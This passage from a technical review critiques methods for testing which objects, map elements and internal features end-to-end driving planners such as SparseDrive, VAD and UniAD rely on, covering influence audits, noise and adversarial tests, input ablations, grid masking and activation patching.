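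Guo and colleagues tested the stability term separately, on 2,000 artificial agents whose influence, plausibility and variability they set directly. Adding the term raised recall from 0.19 to 0.77 for shortcuts that operate only in some environments. Neither SpurGen nor the SparseDrive audit tests the term.

### A stability test that a repair passes automatically

CADET can also suppress the agents it flags by masking them and running the planner again. One way to test whether this makes the planner less sensitive to irrelevant objects is to delete all low-plausibility agents and see whether the plan changes. The stability score is one minus the average distance between the plans before and after the deletion.

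The trouble is that the repair may already have masked the same agents. If $F$ is the set that the repair masks and $P$ the set that the test deletes, the test compares

$$f(Q \setminus F, e) \quad \text{with} \quad f(Q \setminus (F \cup P), e)$$

When $F$ contains all of $P$, the two inputs are identical, so the score is exactly 1 for any planner. A repair that masked every pedestrian would therefore score perfectly on a test that deletes pedestrians, even though it would be extremely dangerous.

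Guo and colleagues point out this flaw. They built a crude repair that masks every object with a plausibility below 0.2, and it scored exactly 1.00 on all four versions of the mock planner. They then proposed two better tests. One deletes objects that SpurGen placed well clear of the corridor, regardless of their plausibility scores. The other inserts a new object beside the road and reruns the audit and masking from the start. On the insertion test, CADET's masking raised stability from 0.82 to 0.97.

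These tests are an improvement, but they are less independent than Guo and colleagues suggest. The deletion test and plausibility both depend on the object's distance from the corridor, although they write that the two share no factor. The crude repair scores 0.99 on the insertion test because it masks the new roadside object along with the others, even though Guo and colleagues describe this test as one that no masking rule can satisfy by deletion.

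CADET masks far fewer objects than the crude repair of masking by influence alone, 13% against 67%. Guo and colleagues rightly conclude that nobody should read a stability score by itself. They also checked whether the planner still reacts to real hazards. When they changed a hazard, the mock planner's plan moved in the right direction 69% of the time, before and after CADET's masking. Masking by influence alone cut this to 17% because it removed many of the hazards.

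### The SparseDrive audit

Guo and colleagues audited a real planner, SparseDrive, on 81 frames from nuScenes. According to Weights & Biases' *The nuScenes Dataset*, the drives have annotations twice a second, so 81 frames are about two drives. Guo and colleagues zeroed the features of 4,016 agent queries one at a time, which leaves some information about each agent in place, as described earlier. They zeroed almost 50 queries per frame, which is nearly every agent that SparseDrive's planning module reads.

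| Agents | Mean relative change in the plan |
|---|---|
| Plausible ($\rho \geq 0.6$) | 0.046 |
| Implausible ($\rho < 0.2$) | 0.005 |
| Most influential implausible agent in each frame | 0.048 |

If a plan covers 30 metres and the edit shortens it evenly, a change of 0.046 moves its end by about 1.4 metres, and a change of 0.005 by 15 centimetres. On average, deleting a plausible agent changes SparseDrive's plan about 9.5 times as much as deleting an implausible one. This is the audit's most reliable result because it doesn't depend on normalized influence or on the threshold for flagging. However, in a later breakdown Guo and colleagues count only 64 plausible agents, with a slightly lower average of 0.041, and many of these could be the same few cars in successive frames.

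Guo and colleagues also conclude that SparseDrive sometimes relies on an irrelevant agent as heavily as on a genuine cause, since 0.048 is about the same as 0.046. But 0.048 is the average for only the most influential implausible agent in each frame, while 0.046 is an ordinary average. The breakdown has 3,151 implausible agents, or about 39 per frame. If their influences followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest of 39 would average about 0.021 by chance alone. Choosing the maximum could therefore account for a good part of the 0.048, though probably not all of it. It would be fairer to compare the most influential implausible agent in each frame with the most influential plausible one.

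The same problem affects the flagged agents. The 150 flagged agents had a mean influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for plausible agents. Guo and colleagues call this "a direct internal signature of causal confusion". However, CADET flags an agent only if its influence is more than half the frame's maximum, and it applies no such filter to the plausible agents.

Suppose a frame has four plausible agents with influences of 0.10, 0.04, 0.02 and 0, and four implausible agents with the same influences. Each group averages 0.04. CADET flags only the implausible agent at 0.10, so the flagged average is 2.5 times the plausible average, even though the planner relies on both groups equally.

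A better comparison group is already available. Flagging by influence alone picked out 2.26 agents per frame, against 1.63 for CADET. The difference is about 50 agents over the whole audit that were influential but too plausible for CADET to flag. Their mean influence would be the right number to compare with 0.056. (The rate of 1.63 per frame also implies 132 flagged agents rather than 150, a discrepancy that Guo and colleagues don't explain.)

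Normalizing by the largest influence in the frame also causes a problem, because it gives some agent a score of 1 even when no agent has much effect on the plan. On a quiet street, deleting a parked car might move the plan by 2 centimetres, and deleting any other agent might move it by less. The parked car would then have an influence of 1 and a plausibility of 0, and CADET would flag it. A rule based on normalized influence alone flags at least one agent in every frame, even for a perfect planner.

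The noise floors that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used for PlanT 2.0 avoid this because they allow a scene to have no relevant objects. The PlanT 2.0 values don't carry over to SparseDrive, but a researcher could measure a similar floor by zeroing agent slots that represent empty road. CADET could then ignore any agent whose effect was no larger than that floor.

### Masking the flagged agents

Guo and colleagues then masked the flagged agents in SparseDrive and compared the new plans with the recorded drives:

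| Version of SparseDrive | Average L2 error (m) | Collision rate | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.89 | 0.00% | 0.887 |
| Influential agents masked | 0.99 | 0.16% | 0.881 |
| CADET's flagged agents masked | 0.96 | 0.08% | 0.896 |

Guo and colleagues treat these changes in L2 error as negligible and conclude that L2 error doesn't measure whether a planner relies on the right things. The conclusion is reasonable, and the blank-image test on VAD also supports it. But masking did raise the error by 8%. The flagged agents may have helped SparseDrive predict the recorded drive, either for good reasons or through a coincidence in the data. Zeroing their features may also have disturbed the planner regardless of what those features represented. Masking the same number of randomly chosen agents would help separate these explanations, but Guo and colleagues ran that control only on the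 mock planners, not on SparseDrive.

The collision figures are very weak evidence. Each of the 81 frames has six planned positions, or 486 in total, so a single overlap is 0.2% of them. An average of 0.08% over three time horizons probably comes from one event.

The rise in stability from 0.887 to 0.896 is therefore the only remaining evidence that masking improved SparseDrive. Real frames have no labels for irrelevant objects, so Guo and colleagues had to use the flawed test, which deletes agents by their plausibility. They describe the result as an upper bound on the true effect. The gain is also small, closing only 8% of the gap to a perfect score. If most of the spurious reliance were on a few flagged agents, masking them should have closed much more of the gap. Perhaps the reliance is spread thinly over many agents, which Guo and colleagues leave for future work. Or zeroing around 40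 of the 50 feature vectors at once may disturb the planner regardless of what those vectors represent.

The unmodified planner also performed worse than usual, with an error of 0.89 metres against the 0.61 that Sun and colleagues reported on the full validation set. Emptying the memory before each frame probably explains some of the difference, and the small selection of frames may explain the rest.

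Guo and colleagues did not audit UniAD or VAD. They write that an audit would require only those planners' software environments, since CADET needs only the agent queries and the plan. This is roughly true of VAD. In UniAD, a deleted agent leaves a trace in the BEV grid, which could make its measured influence too small. CADET would then miss some spurious reliance. It could also exaggerate the importance of other agents, because it divides by the largest influence it measures.

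### When a harmless object is a reason to slow down

CADET's plausibility score estimates whether an object could itself get in the way, but drivers also respond to objects because of what might be near them. Under Rule 206 of the UK's Highway Code, in *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, drivers should go carefully and slowly past parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans, because children may run into the road. A parked van beside the lane has a plausibility of zero. If a planner learned to follow this rule, CADET could flag the van as spurious, and masking it would remove the planner's caution.

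The mailbox in SpurGen is different because it neither hides anyone nor attracts children, so braking for it is a mistake. However, the geometry of a static object beside the road is much the same in both cases. CADET uses the object's class only as a weight multiplied by overlap and urgency, so when those are zero, the result is zero whatever the class.

An agent can also affect the ego vehicle through another agent. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an elderly pedestrian who causes another pedestrian to change course, which makes the ego agent slow down. The elderly pedestrian might never come near the ego agent's path. On a road, a car about to merge in front of the lead car could have the same kind of effect.

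Physical criteria also depend on assumptions about how others will behave. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks for possible collisions by surrounding each vehicle with an ellipse that grows over five seconds to cover the places it might reach. A constant acceleration near a vehicle's physical limit, around 10 metres per second squared, would shift it 125 metres in that time from where it would otherwise be, and the test would mark nearly every object as a collision risk. The paper therefore assumes acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared and braking of at most 3, which reduces the maximum shift to 37.5 metres. The test can thus rule out an object only on the assumption that everyone drives normally.

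### Human labels as a standard

An older approach is to ask people which agents matter. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied models that forecast trajectories, including the self-driving car's own. Five labelers watched each 20-second recording from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every agent whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. The researchers counted an agent as causal if even one labeler marked it, so that they would rarely delete an agent that mattered.

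On average, labelers marked 13% of the agents in a scene as causal. Most of these were marked by all five labelers, but 24% were marked by only one. In the SparseDrive audit, 64 of 4,016 agents (1.6%) were clearly plausible. The 13% and 1.6% aren't directly comparable, because a labeled agent had to matter only once in 20 seconds, while CADET judges a single moment. Still, the physical criterion appears to be considerably stricter.

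Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the non-causal agents and ran the forecasting models again. Each model produced six possible trajectories, and its error was the distance from the best of these to the recorded trajectory. Deleting the agents changed the error by an average of 25% to 38%, depending on the model, whereas a good model's error should hardly have changed. The error often fell, as it did in 43% of scenes for MultiPath++.

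The amount deleted explains a good part of this:

| Agents deleted | Average change in error (m) |
|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.145 |
| All non-causal agents | 0.131 |
| As many non-causal agents as there were causal ones | 0.051 |

When equal numbers of causal and non-causal agents were deleted, deleting the causal ones had almost three times the effect. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that removing most of the agents creates scenes unlike those in training. They also found signs that the models used agents to work out where the road was, since some forecasts ignored the road layout once those agents were gone. A row of parked cars shows where the edge of the road is, but these models shouldn't have needed the cars because they also received a detailed map.

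Rahimi and colleagues criticized both the labels and the test. The labelers didn't have to consider chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, for instance, Roelofs and colleagues expected them to mark only the car directly ahead, even though the first car's braking could affect the ego vehicle. The labelers also judged agents individually, while the test removed them together. When Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians, removing more than two neighbors at once often changed the ego agent's path, even though none of them had an effect individually. In such cases a model ought to change its forecast, and the test would wrongly count the change as a fault.

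Their alternative was to run the simulation with and without each agent, measure how much the ego agent's actual path changed, and compare this true effect with the effect on each model's forecast. The models' errors were about ten times smaller for non-causal agents than for causal ones. The models' main weakness was underestimating the influence of agents that did matter, particularly those that affected the ego agent through another agent. CADET isn't designed to find this fault, since it looks only for agents with too much influence.

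The three standards can disagree about the same agent:

| Agent | CADET's plausibility | Human labels | Simulated removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car beside the lane | Implausible | Causal if one labeler thinks a driver would slow down | Depends on whether the simulated driver slows for parked cars |
| First car in a queue ahead | Plausible, since it is in the corridor | Usually not causal | Causal if its braking reaches the ego vehicle |
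| Pedestrian who makes another step into the road | Implausible unless also heading for the corridor | Easy to miss | Causal |

The planner's own response can't replace these standards. Lusvarghi and colleagues measure relevance by that response and consider this more accurate than human labels. That makes sense for describing the planner, but judging it this way would make every response correct, including braking for a mailbox.

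Checking CADET's results on SparseDrive against human labels would take little work. Several people could watch the recordings of the 150 or so flagged agents and mark those that would make a careful driver slow down or move over. They would also judge a similar number of influential agents that CADET didn't flag, without knowing which agents were flagged. If they found good reasons for caution about as often in both groups, the plausibility score would add little information beyond influence.

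## Perturbing map elements and bird's-eye-view features

CADET's notation covers map elements as well as agents, but the SparseDrive audit deleted only agents. Lanes and grid cells are harder to edit, partly because it isn't obvious what the edited scene should be. A street is still ordinary without the lead car, but removing a lane boundary may create a scene unlike anything in the training data, so a strange plan there is little evidence of how the planner normally drives.

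A lane also affects the plan both directly and through the forecasts for other cars. In VAD, the ego query reads the map queries, and so do the agent queries when forecasting where each car will go. If a researcher deletes the line between the ego lane and the lane to its left, the forecast for a car in the left lane may drift to the right, and the ego vehicle may brake for that car. In that case, the edit caused the braking only by changing the forecast. To separate the two effects, the researcher could hide the line from the ego query alone, then from the agent queries alone.

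Lane information is often redundant as well. A lane has two edges, and the cars driving or parked along it also show where it runs. Deleting one edge may therefore leave the plan unchanged even if the planner relies heavily on lane information, just as deleting one of two blocking cars can.

Grid cells also don't correspond to single things. The cells under the lead car, for example, also describe the lane surface beneath it. UniAD and VAD both build their grids with BEVFormer, a network that combines the camera images with information from earlier frames, so a car blanked out of the current grid can return from the stored grid. Blanking cells may also disturb the information the grid carries about the ego vehicle's own motion. Li and colleagues found that without this information, BEVFormer's detection score fell only from 51.7 to 51.5.

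Replacing the car's cells with cells from an empty stretch of the same lane would probably work better than setting them to zero, because it would remove the car but keep the lane. The replacement cells should come from about the same distance ahead, because cameras capture distant road less clearly.

### CausalVAD's graph and its correction

Tang and colleagues (March 2026) start from a causal graph of VAD, in which each arrow means that the network computes one representation from another:

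$$B \to O,\quad B \to M,\quad O \to A,\quad M \to A,\quad A \to E,\quad M \to E$$

$B$ is the BEV grid, $O$ the object queries, $M$ the map queries, $A$ the agent queries after motion forecasting, and $E$ the ego query. The grid is a common cause of the map and the objects, so they are correlated even where neither influences the other. Tang and colleagues argue that a planner trained on such data can't easily learn how much of the expert's braking to attribute to other cars and how much to the road layout.

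The textbook remedy is backdoor adjustment. If $S$ is the supposed cause, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ a context that influences both, then

$$P(Y \mid do(S=s)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S=s, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The formula weights each context by how common it is overall, instead of by how often it accompanies $S$. Suppose 20% of driving takes place at intersections, but 80% of braking by the car ahead happens there. When the car ahead brakes, the expert slows down 90% of the time at intersections and 60% elsewhere. The ordinary conditional probability of slowing is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. The adjusted probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66.

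Driving data don't come with a list of contexts, so Tang and colleagues construct one. They run a trained VAD over the training set and cluster its queries into 10 typical object contexts, 3 map contexts and 6 agent contexts. Then they train a new network, CausalVAD, with extra modules that estimate how much of each query is predictable from these contexts and subtract a part of it:

$$Q' = Q - G \otimes C$$

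$C$ is the predictable component, and $G$ is a learned gate that sets how much of $C$ to remove. Before planning, for example, the modules use the map contexts to correct agent queries and the agent contexts to correct map queries.

Tang and colleagues call this an approximation of backdoor adjustment, not a proof that the network has found the true causes. The approximation is loose because it assumes that spurious information is simply added to the useful information, so that subtraction can remove it. The training loss is also the same as VAD's and doesn't identify which information is spurious, so the gate learns to remove any information whose removal lowers the loss.

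CausalVAD performs better than VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD it builds on. On nuScenes, average L2 error falls from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate falls from 0.44% to 0.11%. In closed-loop testing on Bench2Drive, the success rate rises from 14.18% to 19.42%, which is still low.

### Noise in the agent and map queries

To check that the improvement comes from better causal structure, Tang and colleagues added uniform random noise to the agent queries or the map queries and measured the plans again:

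| Noise | VAD-tiny: L2 error | VAD-tiny: collisions | CausalVAD: L2 error | CausalVAD: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 m | 0.44% | 0.54 m | 0.11% |
| Agents, 0.7 | 0.84 m | 1.77% | 0.57 m | 0.20% |
| Agents, 0.9 | 0.98 m | 1.87% | 0.63 m | 0.38% |
| Map, 0.7 | 1.08 m | 0.49% | 0.67 m | 0.12% |
| Map, 0.9 | 2.35 m | 2.37% | 0.86 m | 0.49% |

In VAD-tiny, adding noise of strength 0.7 to the agent queries quadruples the collision rate but increases the L2 error by only 10 centimetres. Adding the same amount to the map queries increases the L2 error by 34 centimetres and barely affects the collision rate. If L2 error had been the only metric, the agent queries would have looked nearly unimportant. These results are roughly what one would expect if the planner used agents to avoid collisions and the map to shape its path.

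The figure of 2.35 metres overstates how much the planner depends on the map. When Jiang and colleagues trained a full-size VAD without attention to the map, its error was only 0.86 metres. Strong noise must therefore do more than remove information. It probably puts the ego query into an off-distribution state, unlike any that occurred in training, and this causes the planner to produce a bad trajectory.

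The test measures how strongly the planner reacts to corrupted map queries, which is useful to know. Tang and colleagues conclude that it "quantitatively proves the effective severance of spurious links", but it can't prove this. They describe the noise as amplifying spurious paths such as the one from the map queries back to the grid and on through the objects to the ego query. However, the network computes the map queries from the grid, so noise added to the map queries never reaches the grid. It can travel only forwards, along the routes a good planner should use.

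### Sounder reasoning or less attention to the scene

A planner that ignored the map completely would show no rise in error on this test. So CausalVAD's smaller rise could mean that it has learned to disregard misleading parts of the map, or that it relies less on the map in general.

It isn't even certain that CausalVAD's plans moved less, because the table gives errors against the recorded drive and not the distance between the plans with and without noise. If $a$ is the original planned position, $a'$ the position planned under noise and $y$ the recorded position, then

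$$\big|\lVert a'-y\rVert - \lVert a-y\rVert\big| \;\le\; \lVert a'-a\rVert \;\le\; \lVert a'-y\rVert + \lVert a-y\rVert$$

The change in average error is therefore a lower limit on how far the plan moved. The strongest map noise moved VAD-tiny's plans by between 1.61 and 3.09 metres on average and CausalVAD's by between 0.32 and 1.40 metres. These ranges don't overlap, so CausalVAD reacted less to this noise. For agent noise, the ranges overlap (0.24 to 1.72 metres for VAD-tiny and 0.09 to 1.17 metres for CausalVAD), so either model could have reacted more.

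The noise may also not be equally strong for both models. The two models were trained separately, and if CausalVAD's queries contain larger values, the same noise disturbs them proportionally less. Scaling the noise to the typical size of each model's query values would rule this out.

There is some evidence that CausalVAD still uses the map. On turns, where the road layout matters most, its error is 0.69 metres, compared with 1.07 for VAD-tiny. A better test would use edits with a known correct response. A researcher could add noise only to map elements behind the ego vehicle, which should hardly affect the plan, then replace the lane ahead with one that curves, which should change the plan a lot. A planner that reasons better about the road would react less than VAD-tiny to the first edit and at least as much to the second. If CausalVAD reacted less than VAD-tiny to both, it would just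 be less sensitive to the map.

Tang and colleagues' speed test has the same ambiguity. When the ego vehicle's speed is falsely set to zero, VAD-tiny's error rises to 6.94 metres and CausalVAD's to 4.80. They write that a valid causal model should show more uncertainty or larger errors when the reported speed contradicts the vehicle's changing position, but they then treat CausalVAD's smaller errors as an advantage. They also say that VAD-tiny has no ego-status input, but false speeds change its plans so much that speed must still reach it, presumably through the BEV grid.

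### Noise between UniAD's modules

Adversarial noise, which an attacker optimises to do as much harm as possible, is a harsher test than random noise. In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied it to UniAD in five places at once: the camera images, the agent features from tracking, the map features, the motion module's agent features and the ego query. Over ten rounds, they adjusted all five sets of noise to increase the combined loss of UniAD's modules. For comparison, they also attacked the images alone, once with noise fitted to each image and once with noise that wasn't specific to any image.

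| Attack | Tracking recall | Lane overlap | L2 error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.449 | 31.17% | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| Images, general noise | 0.095 | 19.96% | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| Images, fitted noise | 0.051 | 17.34% | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| All five places | 0.051 | 15.27% | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The full attack causes nearly twice the planning error of fitted image noise, but tracking recall is identical and lane detection is only slightly worse. So most of the additional error probably comes from the noise added after perception. The ego query is a likely source, since the planner starts from it, but Wang and colleagues never attacked one connection at a time, so the experiment can't show which connection is responsible. Ranking the modules by sensitivity would require adding noise of comparable size at each connection separately.

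Adversarial noise also shows only that some change to the features can harm planning. The noise may exploit a weakness that no real scene would trigger, so a large effect isn't evidence that the planner normally relies on the attacked features.

The reverse inference is just as risky. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained planners with adversarial noise to make them more robust. Such a planner can learn to withstand noise in its map features without understanding lanes any better.

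### Why the error can stay low without the scene

General image noise cut UniAD's tracking recall by almost four fifths but added only 22 centimetres to the planning error. The blank-image test on VAD, described earlier, gave a more extreme result. Li and colleagues also tested VAD, whose planner receives ego status, in simulated weather. Rain reduced its map accuracy from 47.0 to 13.0, but L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.45 metres. With simulated glare, the collision rate fell from 0.33% to 0.26%.

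This is because ego status predicts most recorded drives very well. A small network that receives the vehicle's speed, acceleration, turning rate and navigation command, but no images, has an average error of 0.35 metres, slightly lower than the full VAD's 0.37. A planner with this information can score almost as well even when its map or BEV features are severely damaged.

Blank images had a far larger effect on a VAD with no ego status in either its grid or its planner. Li and colleagues report that its error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 metres and its collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. But the rate at which its plans crossed the road boundary barely changed, at 3.82% with images and 3.81% without. Without images, the model drove cautiously on straight roads, where crossings fell from 3.05% to 1.69%, while on turns they rose from 9.13% to 17.6%. Straight driving makes up 87% of the evaluation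 samples, so the small fall there offset the larger rise on turns. (The paper's table has the labels for straight roads and turns swapped, as its text and the overall averages make clear.)

Better use of the map can increase L2 error. When Li and colleagues added map detection to BEV-Planner, their simple baseline, its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but boundary crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60% and the collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Anyone who removes lane information and measures only the average L2 error could therefore conclude that lanes are useless or even harmful.

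Privileged planners have a similar problem. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving that supplies true object positions and a detailed map. A small network that received the ego vehicle's recent motion and the centreline of its route, but no information about other vehicles, got the best open-loop score, 86 out of 100. In closed-loop tests with reactive traffic it scored 54, while a simple rule-based planner that follows the car ahead scored 77, despite an open-loop score of 38.

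Without the centreline, the small network's open-loop score fell from 86 to 72. The vehicle often reaches a bend within nuPlan's eight-second horizon, whereas it can usually continue as before over the three seconds used on nuScenes. A lane edit is therefore more likely to show an effect in longer plans.

Studies that edit a planner's representations should report how far the plan itself moved, separately for straight roads and turns. Where possible, they should also test the edited planner in closed loop.

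### DriveInsight: removing one input at a time

An early closed-loop study of this kind came from Baidu. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a planner called DriveInsight for the CARLA simulator. It combines cameras and lidar into BEV features and also receives a list of separate inputs directly from the simulator, including a map, obstacles and traffic lights. An ego query reads all of these by cross-attention. The Baidu researchers set each input to zero in turn and let the planner drive:

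| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26% |
| Route | 20.64 | 29.03% |
| Target point | 32.64 | 47.47% |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60% |
| BEV features | 51.66 | 80.82% |
| Current speed | 88.61 | 93.36% |
| Past speeds | 93.92 | 99.59% |
| Map | 94.55 | 99.78% |
| Obstacles | 94.86 | 98.43% |
| Stop signs | 94.91 | 99.25% |
| Navigation command | 96.61 | 99.11% |

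The study concludes that the map, obstacles, stop signs and command are insignificant for planning. The differences in score are small. The unedited score matches DriveInsight's result on a benchmark of 32 routes, each 70 metres long, where completely failing one route would lower the score by about 3 points. But small differences don't show that the information is unimportant, because the BEV features can also contain the road and the obstacles. The planner may therefore still have obstacle information after the obstacle list is zeroed. The study didn't test zeroing the list and the BEV features together, which would show how much the planner needs to know about obstacles.

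The redundancy is only partial, since DriveInsight drove badly without BEV features even though it still had the map and the obstacle list. The obstacle list also seems to have some effect. Gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in an input would change the plan, were larger for the list when an obstacle appeared ahead. An average over whole routes can easily hide the effect of an input that matters only for a few seconds.

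DriveInsight has an advantage over most planners for this kind of experiment because its network was trained with some information missing. The Baidu researchers randomly masked certain inputs during training to discourage shortcuts.

Even so, zero can be a meaningful value. A separate set of edits fixed the current speed at 0 metres per second, and the planner crept forward as though starting from rest. Setting the speed input to zero may amount to the same edit, in which case the score of 88.61 is for a planner given a false speed rather than no speed. The route input may have a similar problem. If its points are positions relative to the vehicle, zeros would describe a route that stays at the vehicle's current position, which would fit the very low share of the route completed.

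The other edits support this suspicion. Changing only the route or only the target point had no significant effect on where the vehicle went. When the researchers changed both consistently, the vehicle followed them, even in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road. So a correct target point could compensate for an altered route, but not for a zeroed one. The altered routes may have been less extreme than the zeros, but the different results are a good reason to try more than one replacement value.

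The most convincing edit in the study changed a green traffic light to red. The vehicle slowed and stopped before the line, a specific and correct response that is much more informative than a fall in the driving score. Noise and random masking in the map input did not significantly increase how often the vehicle left the road or got stuck. Li and colleagues at Baidu suggest that the planner could already get the road layout from its BEV features.

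Randomly masking parts of the BEV features led to more collisions, wrong-lane driving and red-light violations, though the paper gives no figures. The red-light violations are surprising because the planner still received the state of the light as a separate input. Perhaps it needed the BEV features to locate the stop line, or perhaps the masking disrupted its use of the other inputs. Random masking can't distinguish between these explanations, but it might help to compare the effect of masking only the cells around the stop line with that of masking an equal number elsewhere.

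### Hiding the edges of the grid

Few studies have masked chosen regions of the BEV grid in a trained planner. The clearest example is a small experiment by Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*. Their planner attends to a grid of 100 by 100 cells. They hid the outer 20 columns on each side, leaving 100 by 60, and tested the planner in closed loop on Bench2Drive.

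| Planner | Success rate | Driving score | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 36.36% | 66.86 | 1.45 m |
| Sides hidden only at test time | 41.37% | 71.79 | 1.45 m |
| Sides hidden in training and testing | 41.97% | 72.40 | 1.53 m |

The second row describes a true representation edit, because the network's weights stay the same. Hiding 40% of the grid made the planner drive better, but the open-loop error didn't change, so someone who tested only in open loop would have missed the effect. The method is sound because an attention mask avoids the problems of zeroing.

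Holtz and colleagues think the planner had memorised roadside landmarks and used them as shortcuts. Their attention maps show sharp peaks in distant and often hidden parts of the grid. The improvement after masking is better evidence for this than the attention maps.

The explanation is still uncertain. The increase of 5 percentage points is about 11 of the benchmark's 220 routes and could partly be luck, although the retrained planner improved by a similar amount. Holtz and colleagues also tried masks of other shapes in early experiments, including some based on the map, and found no significant differences between them. The planner may have trouble attending to 10,000 cells at once, whatever they contain. Hiding 4,000 random cells would help distinguish the two explanations.

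Merging cells to reduce their number helped even more. When Holtz and colleagues hid the sides and also trained the planner with each 4 by 4 block of cells merged into one, its success rate reached 57.43%. With 5 by 5 blocks it fell back to 40.91%, probably because too much detail was lost. This fits the idea that too many cells are a problem in themselves, but because they retrained the planner, the results don't show what the original planner was using.

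Map queries have received even less attention than grid cells. CausalVAD's noise test disturbs them, but it doesn't delete or move a particular lane. Other recent work edits learned features instead of parts of the scene. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few active features, each of which ideally has one meaning. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) proposes correcting faulty planners by finding a feature that wrongly influences how the planner scores trajectories and setting it to zero.

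*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) instead strengthens one feature of a planner's query at a time and records how the trajectory changes. It scales each edit to how much that feature normally varies, and CausalVAD's test would benefit from the same scaling. It also includes an edit of size zero, which shows how much the rewriting alone changes the plan. Some features mainly affect braking and others sideways movement. Before using such a feature in place of a lane edit, a researcher would have to show that it represents the lane, for example by checking that it changes when the lane moves but not when only the traffic does.

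## Whether representation edits are cleaner evidence than pixel edits

Instead of changing a planner's tokens or grid, a researcher can paint the lead car out of the camera images and run the whole model again. This is a pixel edit. Gerstenecker and colleagues avoided pixel edits in their study of PlanT 2.0 because images are hard to alter in a controlled way, and because a failure in a camera-based planner could come from perception or from planning. The case for editing the representation instead runs as follows:

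1. The edit changes one object and nothing else.
2. The edited state is one that the planner could meet.
3. The token means what its label says.
4. The change in the plan therefore shows what the planner relies on.

This argument nearly works for a privileged planner such as PlanT, but every step is open to a serious objection when the planner computes its tokens from camera images.

### Changing one object and nothing else

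In PlanT, deleting the lead car's row before the first layer removes all the planner's information about that car, but it doesn't undo the car's effects on other vehicles. If a van in the next lane slowed down to let the lead car merge, the van is still slow after the deletion. That would matter for predicting how traffic would flow without the lead car. It matters much less in a test of the planner, where the aim is to find out how the plan depends on one row while the others stay fixed.

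A camera-based planner has usually spread information about the car to other places before the researcher makes the edit. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied the same problem in image classifiers. They ran a classifier on an image with a misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird, and again on a matched image without the cue. They then went back to the first run, replaced the internal states at the cue's location in one layer with those from the second run, and let the remaining layers finish. Their score for layer $l$ is

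$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $z$ is the classifier's original support for its answer, $z_l$ is its support after the replacement, and $z_{\text{removed}}$ is its support when the cue is missing from the image. A score of 1 means that the local replacement does as much as removing the cue from the image. A score near 0 means that it does almost nothing.

Wang and Lu found that information about the cue starts to spread beyond its original location while the score is still high. In later layers the score drops and stays low, so a replacement at exactly the right place no longer undoes the cue's effect. They didn't test planners, but SparseDrive's agents also exchange information before planning, so a late edit there could fail the same way.

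To keep information about a deleted car from reaching the planner by another route, researchers can edit earlier in the network or edit every representation that could hold the car. They can also build planners with fewer such representations. In *NTR* (2026), the planner receives visual information only through a small set of scene tokens, and the network discards the finer image features they are computed from. But each scene token is a compressed summary of image content rather than a record of one road user, so researchers can't remove the lead car by deleting its token.

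### Reaching a state the planner could meet

An edited row in PlanT can be an ordinary input, but a zeroed query in SparseDrive may be a vector no camera image could produce. Taking the replacement from a run on another input, as resampling does, doesn't guarantee a normal state either, though it seems safer. This method, called activation patching, is standard in research on language models. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose two internal numbers normally stay within a circle of radius $r$ around their average. One real state lies at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$, measured from the centre. Combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre, outside the circle. In a planner, giving the lead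 car's box the feature vector of a parked van creates a mixture of this kind.

Grant and colleagues found that three popular editing methods push internal states outside their normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the shift, but it can mislead researchers if the shift activates a hidden pathway, a computation that the network never uses on normal inputs. For example, zeroing the lead car's query might make a planner speed up because the zeroed vector triggers a default plan to drive straight on. The researcher would see the expected result and wrongly conclude that the planner had been slowing down for the lead car.

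Measuring how far an edited state is from normal ones may not reveal whether the edit produced the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the researchers knew which edits depended on them. Among edits that produced the expected answer on a task about pronouns, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying those that worked through a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The misleading edits tended to be closer to normal states than the genuine ones.

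A better test is to measure what happens after the edit. Liu and Chen kept each later unit within its range from normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway drove individual units out of their usual range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models.

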